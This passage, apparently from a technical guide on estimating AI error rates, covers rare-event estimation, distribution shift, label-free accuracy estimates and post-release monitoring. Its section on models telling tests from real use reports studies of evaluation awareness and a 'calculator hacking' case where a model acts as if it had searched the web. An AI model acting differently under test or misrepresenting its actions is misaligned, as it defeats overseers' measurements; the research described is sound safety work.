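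The forecasts were off by 1.7 powers of ten on average, a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, a factor of more than 3,000. Most of these probabilities were very small, so the predicted and actual risks could both be close to zero even with a miss that large.

In most of these tests, the researchers calculated the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes a single run, because measuring how often a model gives any harmful answer requires many samples per query. A model might be unlikely to write that sentence but still give the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment with repeated sampling, the forecasts correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

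Angell and colleagues replaced the stand-ins with their importance-sampling estimates and reported accurate forecasts for new queries. This was an easier test, because they randomly assigned 30% of the rewordings of their 309 requests to a set for making the forecast and 70% to a set for checking it. The second set was therefore only about twice as large as the first, and most of its queries were rewordings of requests already in the first.

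Jones and colleagues tested increases of up to three powers of ten, and only for queries from the same source. Extending the line from 1,000 queries to a billion covers six powers of ten, and requires assuming that the billion queries are of the same kinds as the first thousand and that nobody studies the model's weaknesses and adapts.

### Silent failures and how to detect them

These methods can all produce a low, apparently precise estimate when the true error rate is much higher. Each has its own weak point, and testers can check for it:

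| Method | How it can fail unnoticed | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | Errors occur where the testers' distribution rarely looks | Calculate the effective number of errors, and repeat with a different distribution |
| Splitting | All the copies descend from a few inputs and miss other kinds of error | Count the surviving ancestors, and see whether more changes per copy alter the estimate |
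| Activation-based estimates | Independence fails, or the activations match no real input | Compare the estimates with direct samples at higher error rates, and look for real inputs that cause the error |
| Weighted ensemble sampling | The groups do not separate harmful answers from harmless ones | Report how many runs give zero, and try other groupings |
| Extrapolation | The line bends beyond the observed queries | Fit the line to a tenth of the queries and forecast the riskiest of the rest |

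The effective number of errors is the square of the sum of the errors' weights, divided by the sum of their squared weights. In the billing example, 100 errors with equal weights give an effective number of 100. Adding the one unexpected error found among ordinary disputes lowers it to 1.2, because the estimate now depends almost entirely on that dispute. The number drops only after such an error appears, so a high number does not prove that the testers looked in the right places.

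Repeated runs can also give the same wrong answer. When Liu and colleagues grouped answers at random, 91.2% of the runs gave an estimate of zero. At that rate, ten runs would all give zero about 40% of the time, and a tester who trusted their agreement would conclude that toxic stories never occurred. The estimate is still unbiased, because the occasional run that finds a toxic story gives a figure far above the true rate, but most testers have only a few runs.

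A stronger check is to try the method on errors with a known rate. Testers can choose a milder error that is common enough to count directly, as Webb and colleagues did when they compared splitting with 10 billion random draws. They can also plant a fault that affects a known share of inputs, without telling the people running the estimate where it is. If the method misses the planted fault, it could miss a natural one too. Finding the planted fault is less conclusive, since natural faults may be harder to find.

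Testers should also report the upper bound from direct sampling alone. In the billing example, 100,000 ordinary disputes without an error give an upper bound on their error rate of about 30 in a million, by the rule of three. The estimate of one in a million depends on the belief that only shared names cause errors. A buyer who doubts that belief should use the bound, which is 30 times higher.

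## When deployed inputs differ from tested ones

Every interval so far describes the error rate on the distribution that supplied the test inputs. If the inputs in use come from a different distribution, an estimate can miss the deployment error rate for two reasons:

observed rate − deployment rate = (observed rate − test-distribution rate) + (test-distribution rate − deployment rate).

Running more tests shrinks the sampling error in the first bracket but doesn't change the gap in the second, because neither rate there depends on the number of tests.

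Suppose the billing service gets 1% of disputes like those in the test wrong, and 3% of disputes in use. A test of 100 disputes that finds one error gives a Wilson interval of 0.2% to 5.4%, which contains the deployment rate. A test of 10,000 that finds 100 errors gives 0.8% to 1.2%, which excludes it. The larger test estimates the error rate on test-like disputes more precisely, but its narrow interval makes it harder to suspect that the deployment rate is different.

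### Three kinds of shift

A distribution shift is any difference between the test distribution and the deployment distribution. Write x for an input and y for its correct answer. The probability of meeting the pair can be split in two ways,

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y given x) = P(y) · P(x given y),

and the three standard kinds of shift each change one of these factors.

| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
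|---|---|---|---|
| Input shift (covariate shift) | How often each input occurs | The correct answer to each input | An airport starts night flights, so the sign detector receives more dark images |
| Label shift | How often each correct answer occurs | What inputs with a given answer look like | A clinic begins to see patients with more cancer, but tumours look the same as before |
| Concept shift | The correct answer to a given input | How often each input occurs | The billing company cuts its refund period from 60 days to 30, so advice about a 45-day-old charge becomes wrong |

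After an input shift or a label shift, the old verdicts are still correct, and testers may be able to reweight them. The two tests of dogs and cats in Wiesbrock's example differ by a label shift, so reweighting could reconcile them. After a concept shift, the old verdicts are out of date, and somebody has to judge the outputs again. Testers cannot detect this shift from unlabelled inputs, because customers write the same messages before and after the refund policy changes.

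Real changes often combine all three. A new hospital may have different scanners, sicker patients and its own rule for what counts as a tumour.

### How far the error rate can move

Testers who know only what share of use is new can bound the error rate in the same way as for users missing from a log. If 5% of use is of an untested kind and the tested error rate of 1% holds for the rest, the error rate in deployment lies between 0.95 × 1% = 0.95% and 0.95% + 5% = 5.95%.

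Total variation distance extends this to any two distributions. If P(x) is the probability of an input in use and Q(x) its probability in the test, the distance is

TV = ½ · Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|.

The difference between the two error rates is Σ (P(x) − Q(x)) · e(x), where e(x) marks an error. It is largest when the model errs on every input that is more common in use than in testing and on no others. Since P and Q each sum to 1, those inputs gain as much probability as the others lose, and that amount is TV. The deployment rate therefore lies within TV of the test-distribution rate, provided the correct answers have not changed. In the example, TV is 5%, so the limits are 0% and 6%. This range is slightly wider than 0.95% to 5.95% because the calculation does not use the fact that the tested kinds of input kept their relative proportions.

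*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) describes bounds of this form as the classical answer to the problem, but these bounds are often too loose to use. Suppose 10% of tested disputes are complicated and 30% of disputes in use are. The total variation distance is then 20%, so the bound allows the error rate to rise by 20 percentage points. If the model's error rate is 1% on routine disputes and 20% on complicated ones, its overall error rate rises from 2.9% to 6.7%, or 3.8 points.

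The problem is much worse for photographs and text. If every photograph from a new camera has one dead pixel, the old and new photographs have no image in common, so TV is 100% even if the pixel never affects the model's output. Testers also cannot measure TV by comparing samples, because two samples of 10,000 long prompts from the same source may not share a single prompt.

Ben-David and colleagues published a less demanding bound in 2010. It limits the deployment error rate to the sum of three quantities:

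- the model's error rate on the test distribution
- the largest change, for any two models of the same family, in how often they disagree with each other when they move from tested to deployed inputs
- the lowest combined error rate that any one model in the family could achieve on the two distributions.

A dead pixel affects this bound only if models of that family can respond to it. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) lists the resulting distance, the HΔH divergence, and total variation as usual choices. But large neural networks can respond to almost anything, so some pair of them could agree on every photograph without the dead pixel and disagree on every photograph with it, which again makes the distance as large as possible. A tester also cannot know the lowest combined error rate without labels for deployed inputs, and with those labels could estimate the deployment error rate directly.

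### Reweighting tested inputs to match use

Under input shift, testers can estimate the error rate in use, rather than only bound it, if they know how much more or less common each input is in use than in the test. They apply the importance-sampling formula, (1/n) · Σ w(x) · e(x), to the n tested inputs, with w(x) = P(x)/Q(x), where P is the distribution of inputs in use and Q is the distribution in the test. Here they have to accept the test's Q instead of choosing one to suit the problem. If Q leaves out a kind of input that occurs in use, reweighting cannot correct for the omission.

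Kinds of input that were rare in the test cause trouble even when they are present. Suppose a test of 1,000 billing disputes includes only ten in Spanish, and the company then expands into a region that makes Spanish 30% of its disputes. The weights are

- Spanish disputes: 0.30 / 0.01 = 30
- English disputes: 0.70 / 0.99 = 0.71.

If the service erred on two of the Spanish disputes and ten of the English ones, the raw error rate is 1.2% and the reweighted rate is (2 × 30 + 10 × 0.71) / 1,000 = 6.7%. One fewer Spanish error would have made the reweighted rate 3.7%, and one more would have made it 9.7%.

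The usual formula for the effective sample size of a weighted sample is

effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w²,

which gives 105 here. Even that is too generous, because the formula treats errors as equally common at every weight, and in this case most of the weighted errors come from ten disputes. The standard error of the reweighted rate is about 3.8 percentage points, which 43 random draws from the new mix would match. Testing another 290 Spanish disputes would reduce it to about 0.7 points.

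When inputs do not fall into obvious groups, testers can train a classifier to tell tested inputs from deployed ones. If it was trained on equal numbers of each and gives a tested input a probability s of coming from deployment, that input's weight is s/(1 − s). An input with s = 0.97 gets a weight of about 32, and one with s = 0.99 gets 99, so a small error in s can triple the influence of one test. If the classifier separates the two sets perfectly, they do not overlap and reweighting cannot work.

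### Rebuilt test sets

The gap can be large even when researchers try to avoid one. To study test-set reuse, Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with 2,000 and 10,000 images respectively. They took new images from the original sources (Flickr, for ImageNet), kept to a similar range of upload dates, and reused the original instructions for the people who checked the labels.

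Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The most accurate ImageNet model's error rate rose from 17.1% (95% interval 16.8% to 17.5%) on the old images to 27.8% on the new ones. The best CIFAR-10 model's error rate almost tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%.

Sampling error could not explain the drop in accuracy, because the confidence intervals for the new ImageNet set extended at most one percentage point in either direction. Reuse of the original test set was also an unlikely cause, so Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, the models nearly recovered their original accuracy.

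They had tried to prevent this difference by measuring each candidate image's selection frequency, the share of paid annotators who agreed that it showed the labelled object, and matching the new set to the old one on that measure. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that the matching was flawed because each selection frequency came from about ten annotators and was therefore noisy. The Flickr candidates generally had lower true selection frequencies than ImageNet's images, so a high measured frequency was more likely to be an overestimate for a candidate than for an ImageNet image.

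Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching fair coins with rigged coins that always land heads. If someone tosses every fair coin ten times and keeps only those that land heads each time, the kept coins have the same record as the rigged ones, but they will still land tails half the time on later tosses.

With 40 new annotators per image, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones. Correcting for the bias left 3.6 ± 1.5 percentage points of the original 11.7-point drop unexplained, so about two-thirds of the drop came from an accidental preference for harder images. Reweighting a test by a noisy measurement, such as a language model's rating of each dispute's difficulty, will likewise make the two sets seem to match when their underlying difficulty still differs.

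### New hospitals, regions and programs

The researchers who rebuilt ImageNet wanted the new distribution to match the old one. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of ten datasets, covers cases where the distributions are known to differ. The table gives four of these cases, with the published accuracies converted to error rates.

| Task | What is new in use | In-distribution error | Out-of-distribution error |
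|---|---|---|---|
| Find tumour tissue in microscope images (Camelyon17) | The hospital | 6.8% | 29.7% |
| Predict method and class names in computer code (Py150) | The code repository | 24.6% | 32.1% |
| Classify land use in satellite images (FMoW), worst region | The year | 51.4% | 67.7% |
| Identify which genetic treatment cells received (RxRx1) | The laboratory batch | 60.2% | 70.1% |

Gaps like these can have two causes. The model may not have been trained on inputs like the new ones, or the new inputs may be harder for any model. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, for example, which would make its heads harder to count even for a model trained on local fields. To separate the causes, WILDS trained a second model on a mixture of old and new data where possible and tested both models on the same new inputs. The in-distribution figures for satellite images and cells come from this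 comparison, but the figure for tumours does not, so some of the tumour gap may be due to harder samples.

A developer can use the distinction to judge whether more training data would help. It is less useful to a hospital about to buy the tumour detector, because the hospital's patients face the 29.7% whatever the cause.

These gaps are larger than a typical shift would produce, because the WILDS team selected datasets with large drops in performance and left out others in which real shifts made little difference.

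### Language models and reworded questions

For language models, rewording a question is enough to make a deployed input differ from a tested one. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini reword about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks in five ways each, keeping the answer options in the same order. They then gave the reworded questions to 34 models. The models' scores fell significantly, but their ranking stayed relatively stable.

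The six benchmarks appeared between 2017 and 2020, so many of the models had probably been trained on the original wording. Some of the decline may therefore reflect memorised answers that no longer helped after rewording, which would make the reworded scores a better guide to performance in deployment. Most of the models were also small or old. Six averaged about 24%, roughly the score expected from guessing among four options, so rewording could hardly lower their scores.

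Newer models still have this problem. The *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, reports on more than 500 benchmark runs of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models worked as agents, carrying out tasks with software tools. They often coped well with real technical faults, such as a service that failed to respond, but rewording a request without changing its meaning could make them fail or take different actions. Accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, but a combined measure of consistency, robustness and self-knowledge improved only slightly. The researchers call these findings preliminary because they used few benchmarks.

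### When accuracy rises on old and new inputs together

The gap is often predictable, even when it is large. Recht and colleagues found that a straight line described the relation between old and new ImageNet accuracy:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 percentage points.

A model with 80% accuracy on the old images would be expected to score 68.6% on the new ones. Miller and colleagues used more than 3,000 trained models to test how widely this pattern holds. They plotted accuracies on a probit scale, which stretches the distances near 0% and 100%. The stretching matters for good models. For CIFAR-10, a straight line fitted without it predicts 93.6% for the best model, which scored 95.5%.

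On the probit scale, old accuracy explained 99.6% of the variation in new accuracy for the rebuilt ImageNet and 98.4% for the satellite images. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line relating the two accuracies but not off it. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) notes the same tendency in language models and subtracts its effect before comparing their results on different unfamiliar test sets.

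A developer can use such a line to estimate a new model's deployment error rate. The line has to come from older models that somebody has tested on labelled inputs from both distributions, although *Agreement-on-the-Line* offers a way to estimate it from unlabelled inputs. The method assumes that the new model lies on the old line, and researchers have documented several cases in which models do not:

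- **A new hospital.** On Camelyon17, models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals had accuracies between about 50% and 95% at a new one. Since half the samples contain tumours, 50% is no better than guessing.
- **Added noise.** Miller and colleagues found a weaker relation when they tested CIFAR-10 models on images with random speckles, though fog and changes in brightness preserved it.
- **Different training.** For photographs from wildlife cameras, models that had first trained on ImageNet followed one line and models trained from scratch followed another, much looser one.
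- **Wrong training labels.** *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) trained models on coloured digits, with colours that were a useful clue in training but less so in the new test. When many training labels were wrong and the models fitted them exactly, higher accuracy on familiar inputs went with lower accuracy on new ones. Stopping the training early restored the usual relation.
- **Misleading clues.** *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found a moon-shaped curve instead of a line between accuracies on different subpopulations when the training data contained such clues.

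A tester cannot tell from the familiar data whether one of these exceptions applies. A small random sample from actual use is safer than any fitted line because it requires no assumption about how the old test relates to the new inputs. At an error rate of 3%, an estimate from 300 labelled disputes sampled from deployment has a standard error of about one percentage point.

### Models that can tell a test from real use

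A test can cover the right topics in the right proportions and still differ from real use because its inputs look like test inputs. Suppose every test dispute has an obviously invented customer name and no real dispute does. If the service errs on 1% of disputes with such names and 4% of the rest, the test will measure an error rate of 1% instead of 4%, however many disputes it includes.

Reweighting cannot correct this, because the weights would have to favour tested disputes that look real, and there are none. The test and deployment distributions do not overlap, so the total variation distance between them is 100%. The model may have learned to take more care with inputs that look like tests, without any intention to deceive.

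In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) measured how recognisable OpenAI's tests are. They built on a method by Needham and colleagues (2025), who reported that language models often detect when they are being evaluated. One copy of GPT-5.2 produced the transcripts, and separate copies checked them for three signs.

| Sign | Traditional tests | Production conversations |
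|---|---|---|
| A copy of the model, when asked, classifies the transcript as a test | 98.9% to 100% | 5.38% |
| The model's reasoning considers how its work is overseen | 0.84% to 76.0% | 0.12% |
| The model's reasoning states that it is in an alignment test | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |

The tests were recognizable mainly by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called "solution.py". About 5.38% of production conversations also looked like tests, and many of these came from users who were trying out the model or doing school assignments.

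A high detection rate shows that the model could behave differently in a test, but it does not measure how much the error rate changes. The study offers some evidence of an effect on behaviour, since monitors judged more often in alignment tests than in simulated use that reasoning about being tested had influenced the model's decisions. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside organisation declined to give a verdict on one of Anthropic's models because the model too often wrote that it was in a test.

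Counting such statements can miss models that make the distinction without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of six models. For every model, the classifier scored a random test prompt above a random deployment prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) finds that Beam mentioned being tested about as often in its safety tests as on deployment prompts, excluding tests of resistance to attack. This is encouraging, but Beam may still recognize tests without mentioning it.

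Telling a model that its users are real doesn't help much either. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models estimated a 15% to 55% probability that they were being tested when their instructions described a deployment. The figures were similar or higher with no instructions.

Researchers also have to work out what reveals that an input is a test, because tests and real use usually differ in subject as well as setting. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) provides 413 test transcripts and 333 deployment transcripts for measuring how well a judge can tell them apart. About three-quarters of the test transcripts and just over half of the deployment transcripts are chats. A judge that labelled every chat a test and every coding session real would be right 62% of the time without recognising any sign of testing, so it is essential that the benchmark separates chats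 from coding sessions.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a way to separate the two causes. For the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), it summarised coding tasks that its staff had given to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and reran them in its testing software. If a model identifies these reruns as tests more often than the original sessions, the testing software is probably responsible. The tasks are probably responsible if the model identifies invented tasks as tests more often than real ones run in the same software.

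### Tests built from real conversations

Williams and colleagues tried to remove both causes by building the test from recorded use. Their method has four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Use a language model as a judge to find the share of replies with each kind of misbehaviour.
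4. After release, apply the same judge to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

On all three signs of recognition, the simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of production. The researchers then compared forecasts with results for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the measured rates. When a rate changed by at least half, the forecasts predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, on the kinds of misbehaviour that both covered.

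Overall, the method's forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. But they were better for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by at least half, which are the changes a developer most needs to know about before release.

The worst forecast, for "calculator hacking", was too low by a factor of 21. In this behavior, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the production rate was 35.2. To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer its own recorded conversations again, so any difference from its production rate had to come from the test environment rather than a change in what users asked. The environment caused most of the largest errors. Without its effect, the worst forecast would have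 been off by a factor of about 2.5.

An agent is harder to test this way because its next step depends on files and websites that may have changed since the recording. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had a second language model invent the tools' responses, then showed a third model one real and one invented session and asked which was real. The third model chose the invented session 11.6% of the time at first. This rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, when the second model could consult the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services.

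Outsiders cannot see a company's logs, but they can use public ones such as WildChat, which contains conversations that volunteers had with older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat differed from the production rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent data. Nobody has shown that WildChat forecasts work as well for other companies' models.

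OpenAI researchers devised and tested this method themselves, and their figures leave out business customers, other companies' applications and conversations with attached files. The agreement between forecasts and results does not measure the judge's accuracy, because the same judge produced both.

Recorded conversations also cannot show how people will use an ability that the old model lacked. If such uses make up 5% of conversations after release, then under the simple bound they could add as many as 5,000 cases of misbehaviour per 100,000 conversations. By comparison, calculator hacking, the worst surprise in the study, had a production rate of 35 per 100,000.

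## Tracking the error rate after release

Once a model is in use, testers keep receiving inputs from the deployment distribution, but they know whether the model's output was correct for only a few of them. The billing service might handle 10,000 disputes a week while auditors can judge only 100, and some errors are discovered only when the customer's next bill arrives. Testers can try to estimate the error rate from the unlabelled inputs, or they can update their estimate from the few labelled ones.

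### Estimates without labels

Most methods that need no labels use the model's confidence in its most probable answer. The simplest method, average confidence, estimates accuracy as the mean confidence on deployed inputs. If the mean is 90%, the estimated error rate is 10%.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed average thresholded confidence, or ATC, which has three steps:

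1. Run the model on labelled test inputs and calculate its error rate.
2. Choose a threshold so that the share of test inputs with confidence below it equals that error rate.
3. Use the share of deployed inputs below the same threshold as the estimated error rate in use.

Suppose a model makes two errors on ten test inputs and then receives ten unlabelled inputs in use, with these confidences:

| Inputs | Confidence (%), in ascending order |
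|---|---|
| Test (two errors) | 52, 61, 70, 78, 85, 90, 93, 95, 97, 99 |
| In use | 50, 55, 58, 63, 72, 80, 88, 91, 96, 98 |

Two of the ten test inputs must fall below the confidence threshold, so the threshold can be 65%. Four of the ten inputs in use fall below it, so ATC estimates an error rate of 40%. Average confidence gives an estimate of 25% for the same inputs. The two test errors need not be the two least confident answers, because ATC only matches the number of test inputs below the threshold to the number of test errors.

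A third method trains two copies of the model on the same data with different random settings, then uses the share of inputs received after release on which they disagree as the estimated error rate. On a yes-or-no task, if each copy errs on a share p of inputs and a share s of each copy's errors are also made by the other, they disagree on 2p(1 − s) of inputs. When the copies make any errors, this equals p only if they share exactly half of them. If both err on 20% of inputs and share 90% of their errors, they disagree on only 4% of inputs.

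### How far the estimates miss

Garg and colleagues tested all three methods on shifted data for which they had the correct answers. The table gives some of the average estimation errors, in percentage points, after a standard adjustment of the confidence scores. The ATC column uses a variant that uses all the probabilities instead of only the highest.

| Shifted data | Average confidence | Disagreement | ATC |
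|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts such as the rebuilt test set | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Digits from other collections | 14.8 | 24.4 | 3.5 |
| New kinds of animal within known classes | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| New kinds of object within known classes | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

ATC did best in every row, but all three methods were least accurate on kinds of object missing from the training data.

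Later studies found much larger errors in ATC's estimates. *ALSA* (Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2025) tested ATC on ten shifts in images and text. Its estimates were off by 0.75 points on the rebuilt ImageNet but by 41.55 on a collection of photographs from different sources. They were off by 25 points on average on a network of scientific papers that changed over time. The paper's own method, also called ALSA, uses the raw scores from which a model calculates its probabilities. It learns from labelled test data which patterns of scores usually accompany correct answers, then estimates the probability that the model's answer for each deployed input is correct. The two versions of ALSA were off by 0.3 to 8.4 points on images and text, though ATC was more accurate on the rebuilt ImageNet.

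In *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025) add a second signal, which is how evenly the model's predictions are spread over the possible answers. After a shift, a model may confidently give the same few answers to almost every input. Their best measure, which combines confidence with this spread, explained on average 98% of the variation in accuracy between test sets, compared with 89% for ATC. For one model, ATC explained only 41%.

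However, an estimate can rise and fall with accuracy and still be far from it. On the network of papers, ATC's estimates for one model had a correlation of 0.98 with the true accuracies but were off by 25 points. Testers would need labelled data from several shifts to turn the combined measure into an error rate. The measure also became less reliable when the rarest class was less than 40% as common as the most common one, which would be a serious problem for a sign detector if only one image in a hundred contained a sign.

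*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces FRAP, which blends the model's predictions with those of a second model trained on a much wider range of images and uses the blend in place of the missing labels. Over 18 datasets, FRAP's estimates were off by 6.5 points on average, compared with about 8.5 for ATC, 12.3 for average confidence and 14.9 for disagreement. It was the best method on only six of the datasets, and on digits it was off by 12.4 points, compared with 2.0 for average confidence. When the researchers replaced the second model's predictions with random ones, FRAP was off by 8.1 points on average, still slightly better than ATC. Much of its advantage over the older methods therefore comes from something other than the second model's knowledge.

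All these tests used models that choose from a fixed list of answers. Even for these models, the estimates were typically off by several percentage points, which is more than the billing service's 2.5% threshold. Such methods can warn that accuracy may have fallen sharply, but they cannot confirm that an error rate is low.

### Why unlabelled inputs are not enough

No refinement makes these methods work for every shift. Suppose a program reports a tumour whenever a scan contains a shadow. Testers have labels for 1,000 scans, of which 270 contain a shadow. After release, 480 scans in 1,000 contain one. The table shows two possible explanations for the increase.

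| Scans per 1,000 | Test | In use, if more patients have tumours | In use, if shadows are more common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour with shadow | 90 | 360 | 160 |
| Tumour without shadow | 10 | 40 | 7 |
| Healthy with shadow | 180 | 120 | 320 |
| Healthy without shadow | 720 | 480 | 513 |
| **Error rate** | **19%** | **16%** | **33%** |

In the first case, a label shift, 90% of tumours still produce a shadow. In the second, an input shift, a third of shadows still come from tumours. The program receives the same scans and gives the same answers in both cases, but its error rate differs. An estimate based only on the scans and answers would be the same in both cases, so it must be wrong in at least one.

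Garg and colleagues use the same pair of shifts to illustrate a general proof. Testers can recover the accuracy of an arbitrary model from labelled test data and unlabelled deployed inputs only if their assumptions about the shift determine how probable each answer is for each deployed input. Every label-free method therefore depends on an assumption that the unlabelled data cannot confirm:

| Method | What has to be true in use |
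|---|---|
| Average confidence | Mean confidence equals accuracy |
| ATC | The share of inputs below the old threshold still equals the share of errors |
| Disagreement | The copies share the right proportion of their errors (half, on a yes-or-no task) |
| ALSA | A given pattern of raw scores is as likely to be correct as it was in the test |
| Confidence and spread | The classes are fairly balanced, and the relation to accuracy matches that in earlier labelled shifts |
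| FRAP | The correct answers have not changed, and the blended predictions are a good substitute for them |

A concept shift, such as the change in the refund period, would break all of these assumptions at once.

### Checking labelled samples as they arrive

A random sample of judged disputes avoids these assumptions, but the verdicts have to be complete. Suppose 3% of disputes each month involve a severe error, and auditors can recognise half of these errors only after the next bill. The latest month will then always seem to have an error rate of 1.5%, compared with 3% for earlier months, so the service will always seem to be improving. Auditors should follow every sampled dispute for the same length of time before counting it.

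Frequent checks also raise the chance that at least one interval will miss the true error rate. If auditors compute a 95% interval from each week's sample, each interval has about a 5% chance of missing. Over 52 weeks, the chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%, even if the error rate never changes. Pooling all the verdicts so far reduces this chance because successive intervals share most of their data. But the chance is still about 32% over 50 evenly spaced checks, and it approaches 100% as the number of checks grows.

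A confidence sequence solves this problem. It gives an interval after every verdict, and the chance that any of these intervals ever misses the true rate is at most 5%. To construct one, the analyst keeps a score for each candidate error rate p, starting at 1. Before each verdict, the analyst predicts the chance of an error, q, from earlier verdicts alone. An error then multiplies the score by q/p, and a correct output multiplies it by (1 − q)/(1 − p). If p is the true rate, the average multiplier is

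p · q/p + (1 − p) · (1 − q)/(1 − p) = 1,

so the score has no tendency to grow, whatever the predictions. A result called Ville's inequality shows that such a score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The analyst discards each candidate whose score reaches 20, and the remaining rates form the interval.

One simple prediction is q = (errors so far + 1) / (verdicts so far + 2). After n verdicts with k errors, the interval then contains the rates at which the probability of exactly k errors is above 1/(20(n + 1)). For 12 errors in 400 disputes, it runs from 0.8% to 7.3%, compared with 1.7% to 5.2% for the Wilson interval. It is wider because it allows checking after every verdict and stopping at any time.

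### A plan that signals only a rise

A company mainly needs a warning when its service gets worse. Suppose the billing service had an error rate of 1% at release and the company wants to know if it reaches 2.5%. A severe error is 2.5 times as probable at the higher rate, while an acceptable dispute is 0.975/0.99 = 0.985 times as probable. On a logarithmic scale, one error therefore counts as much as 60 acceptable disputes, which gives a simple rule:

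- add 60 points for each severe error
- subtract 1 point for each acceptable dispute, but never go below zero
- signal when the total reaches 300.

Statisticians call this a CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. A rise of 300 points means that the recent verdicts are about 100 times as probable at an error rate of 2.5% as at 1%. If auditors judge 100 random disputes a week, the average time to a signal is roughly:

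| True error rate | Disputes judged before a signal | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 22,500 | 4.3 years |
| 1.5% | 2,500 | 25 weeks |
| 2.5% | 490 | 5 weeks |
| 5% | 150 | 1.5 weeks |

The first row gives the average wait for a false alarm. If each verdict takes four weeks to arrive, the delays in the other rows grow by four weeks. The company can shorten these delays by judging more disputes each week, or by signalling at a lower total, which causes more false alarms. A rise from 1% to 1.5% takes about half a year to detect because the two rates produce similar samples.

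The floor at zero prevents a run of good weeks from delaying the detection of a later problem. Without it, 20 weeks at an error rate of 1% would bring the total to about −780, and if the error rate then rose to 2.5%, the total would take about 15 weeks to return to zero. Combining weeks also helps. A rule that is applied to each week separately and signals at five errors gives a false alarm about every 290 weeks, but takes more than nine weeks on average to detect a rise to 2.5%.

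*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) presents CALD, a method meant to detect harmful change without labels for the new data. It applies to models that read a table of labelled examples and predict the answers for new rows. CALD briefly retrains part of the model to contradict its own answers on a new batch while staying correct on a small labelled set. These aims conflict when the batch resembles familiar data, so the model does worse on the labelled set. They conflict less if the batch is very different, so CALD raises an alarm when the model does unusually well on the labelled set. In tests on 14 datasets, it gave fewer false alarms than other methods when a shift did no harm.

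With K calibration runs on familiar data and a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, the chance of a false alarm on one batch is at most 5% + 1/(K + 1), or 6% for 99 runs. This limit does not apply to the study's main comparison, in which the researchers used known shifted data to choose a setting. The proof that the method detects shifts covers only extreme shifts, and none of the ten datasets the researchers checked met its condition. False alarms would also accumulate if the method were used weekly, and it would miss a change in the correct answers if the inputs did not change too.

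### Missing and vague incident reports

Companies also learn of errors from complaints and accident reports, which cost little to collect but omit the errors nobody noticed. They can use a random audit to estimate how many are missing. If auditors find 20 severe errors and customers had reported 5 of them, about a quarter of severe errors lead to a report. Sixty reports of severe errors in a month then suggest about 240 severe errors. The 95% Wilson interval for 5 in 20 runs from 11% to 47%, so the total could plausibly be anywhere from 128 to 536. A new "report a problem" button could double the number of reports even if the error rate stayed the same, so auditors need to measure the reported share again whenever the reporting process changes.

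Records can also be too vague. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that decides whether to intervene in a self-driving car's plans. It can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by missing a danger, but some logs record only that it failed. The researchers use conservative Bayesian inference, with assessors who begin 90% confident that the monitor fails at most about once in ten billion decisions.

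Knowing the type of failure makes no difference until a failure occurs. If the monitor fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions, an assessor who knows the type needs about 10 trillion further correct decisions to regain 95% confidence in the earlier claim, while one who knows only that a failure occurred needs about a thousandth as many.

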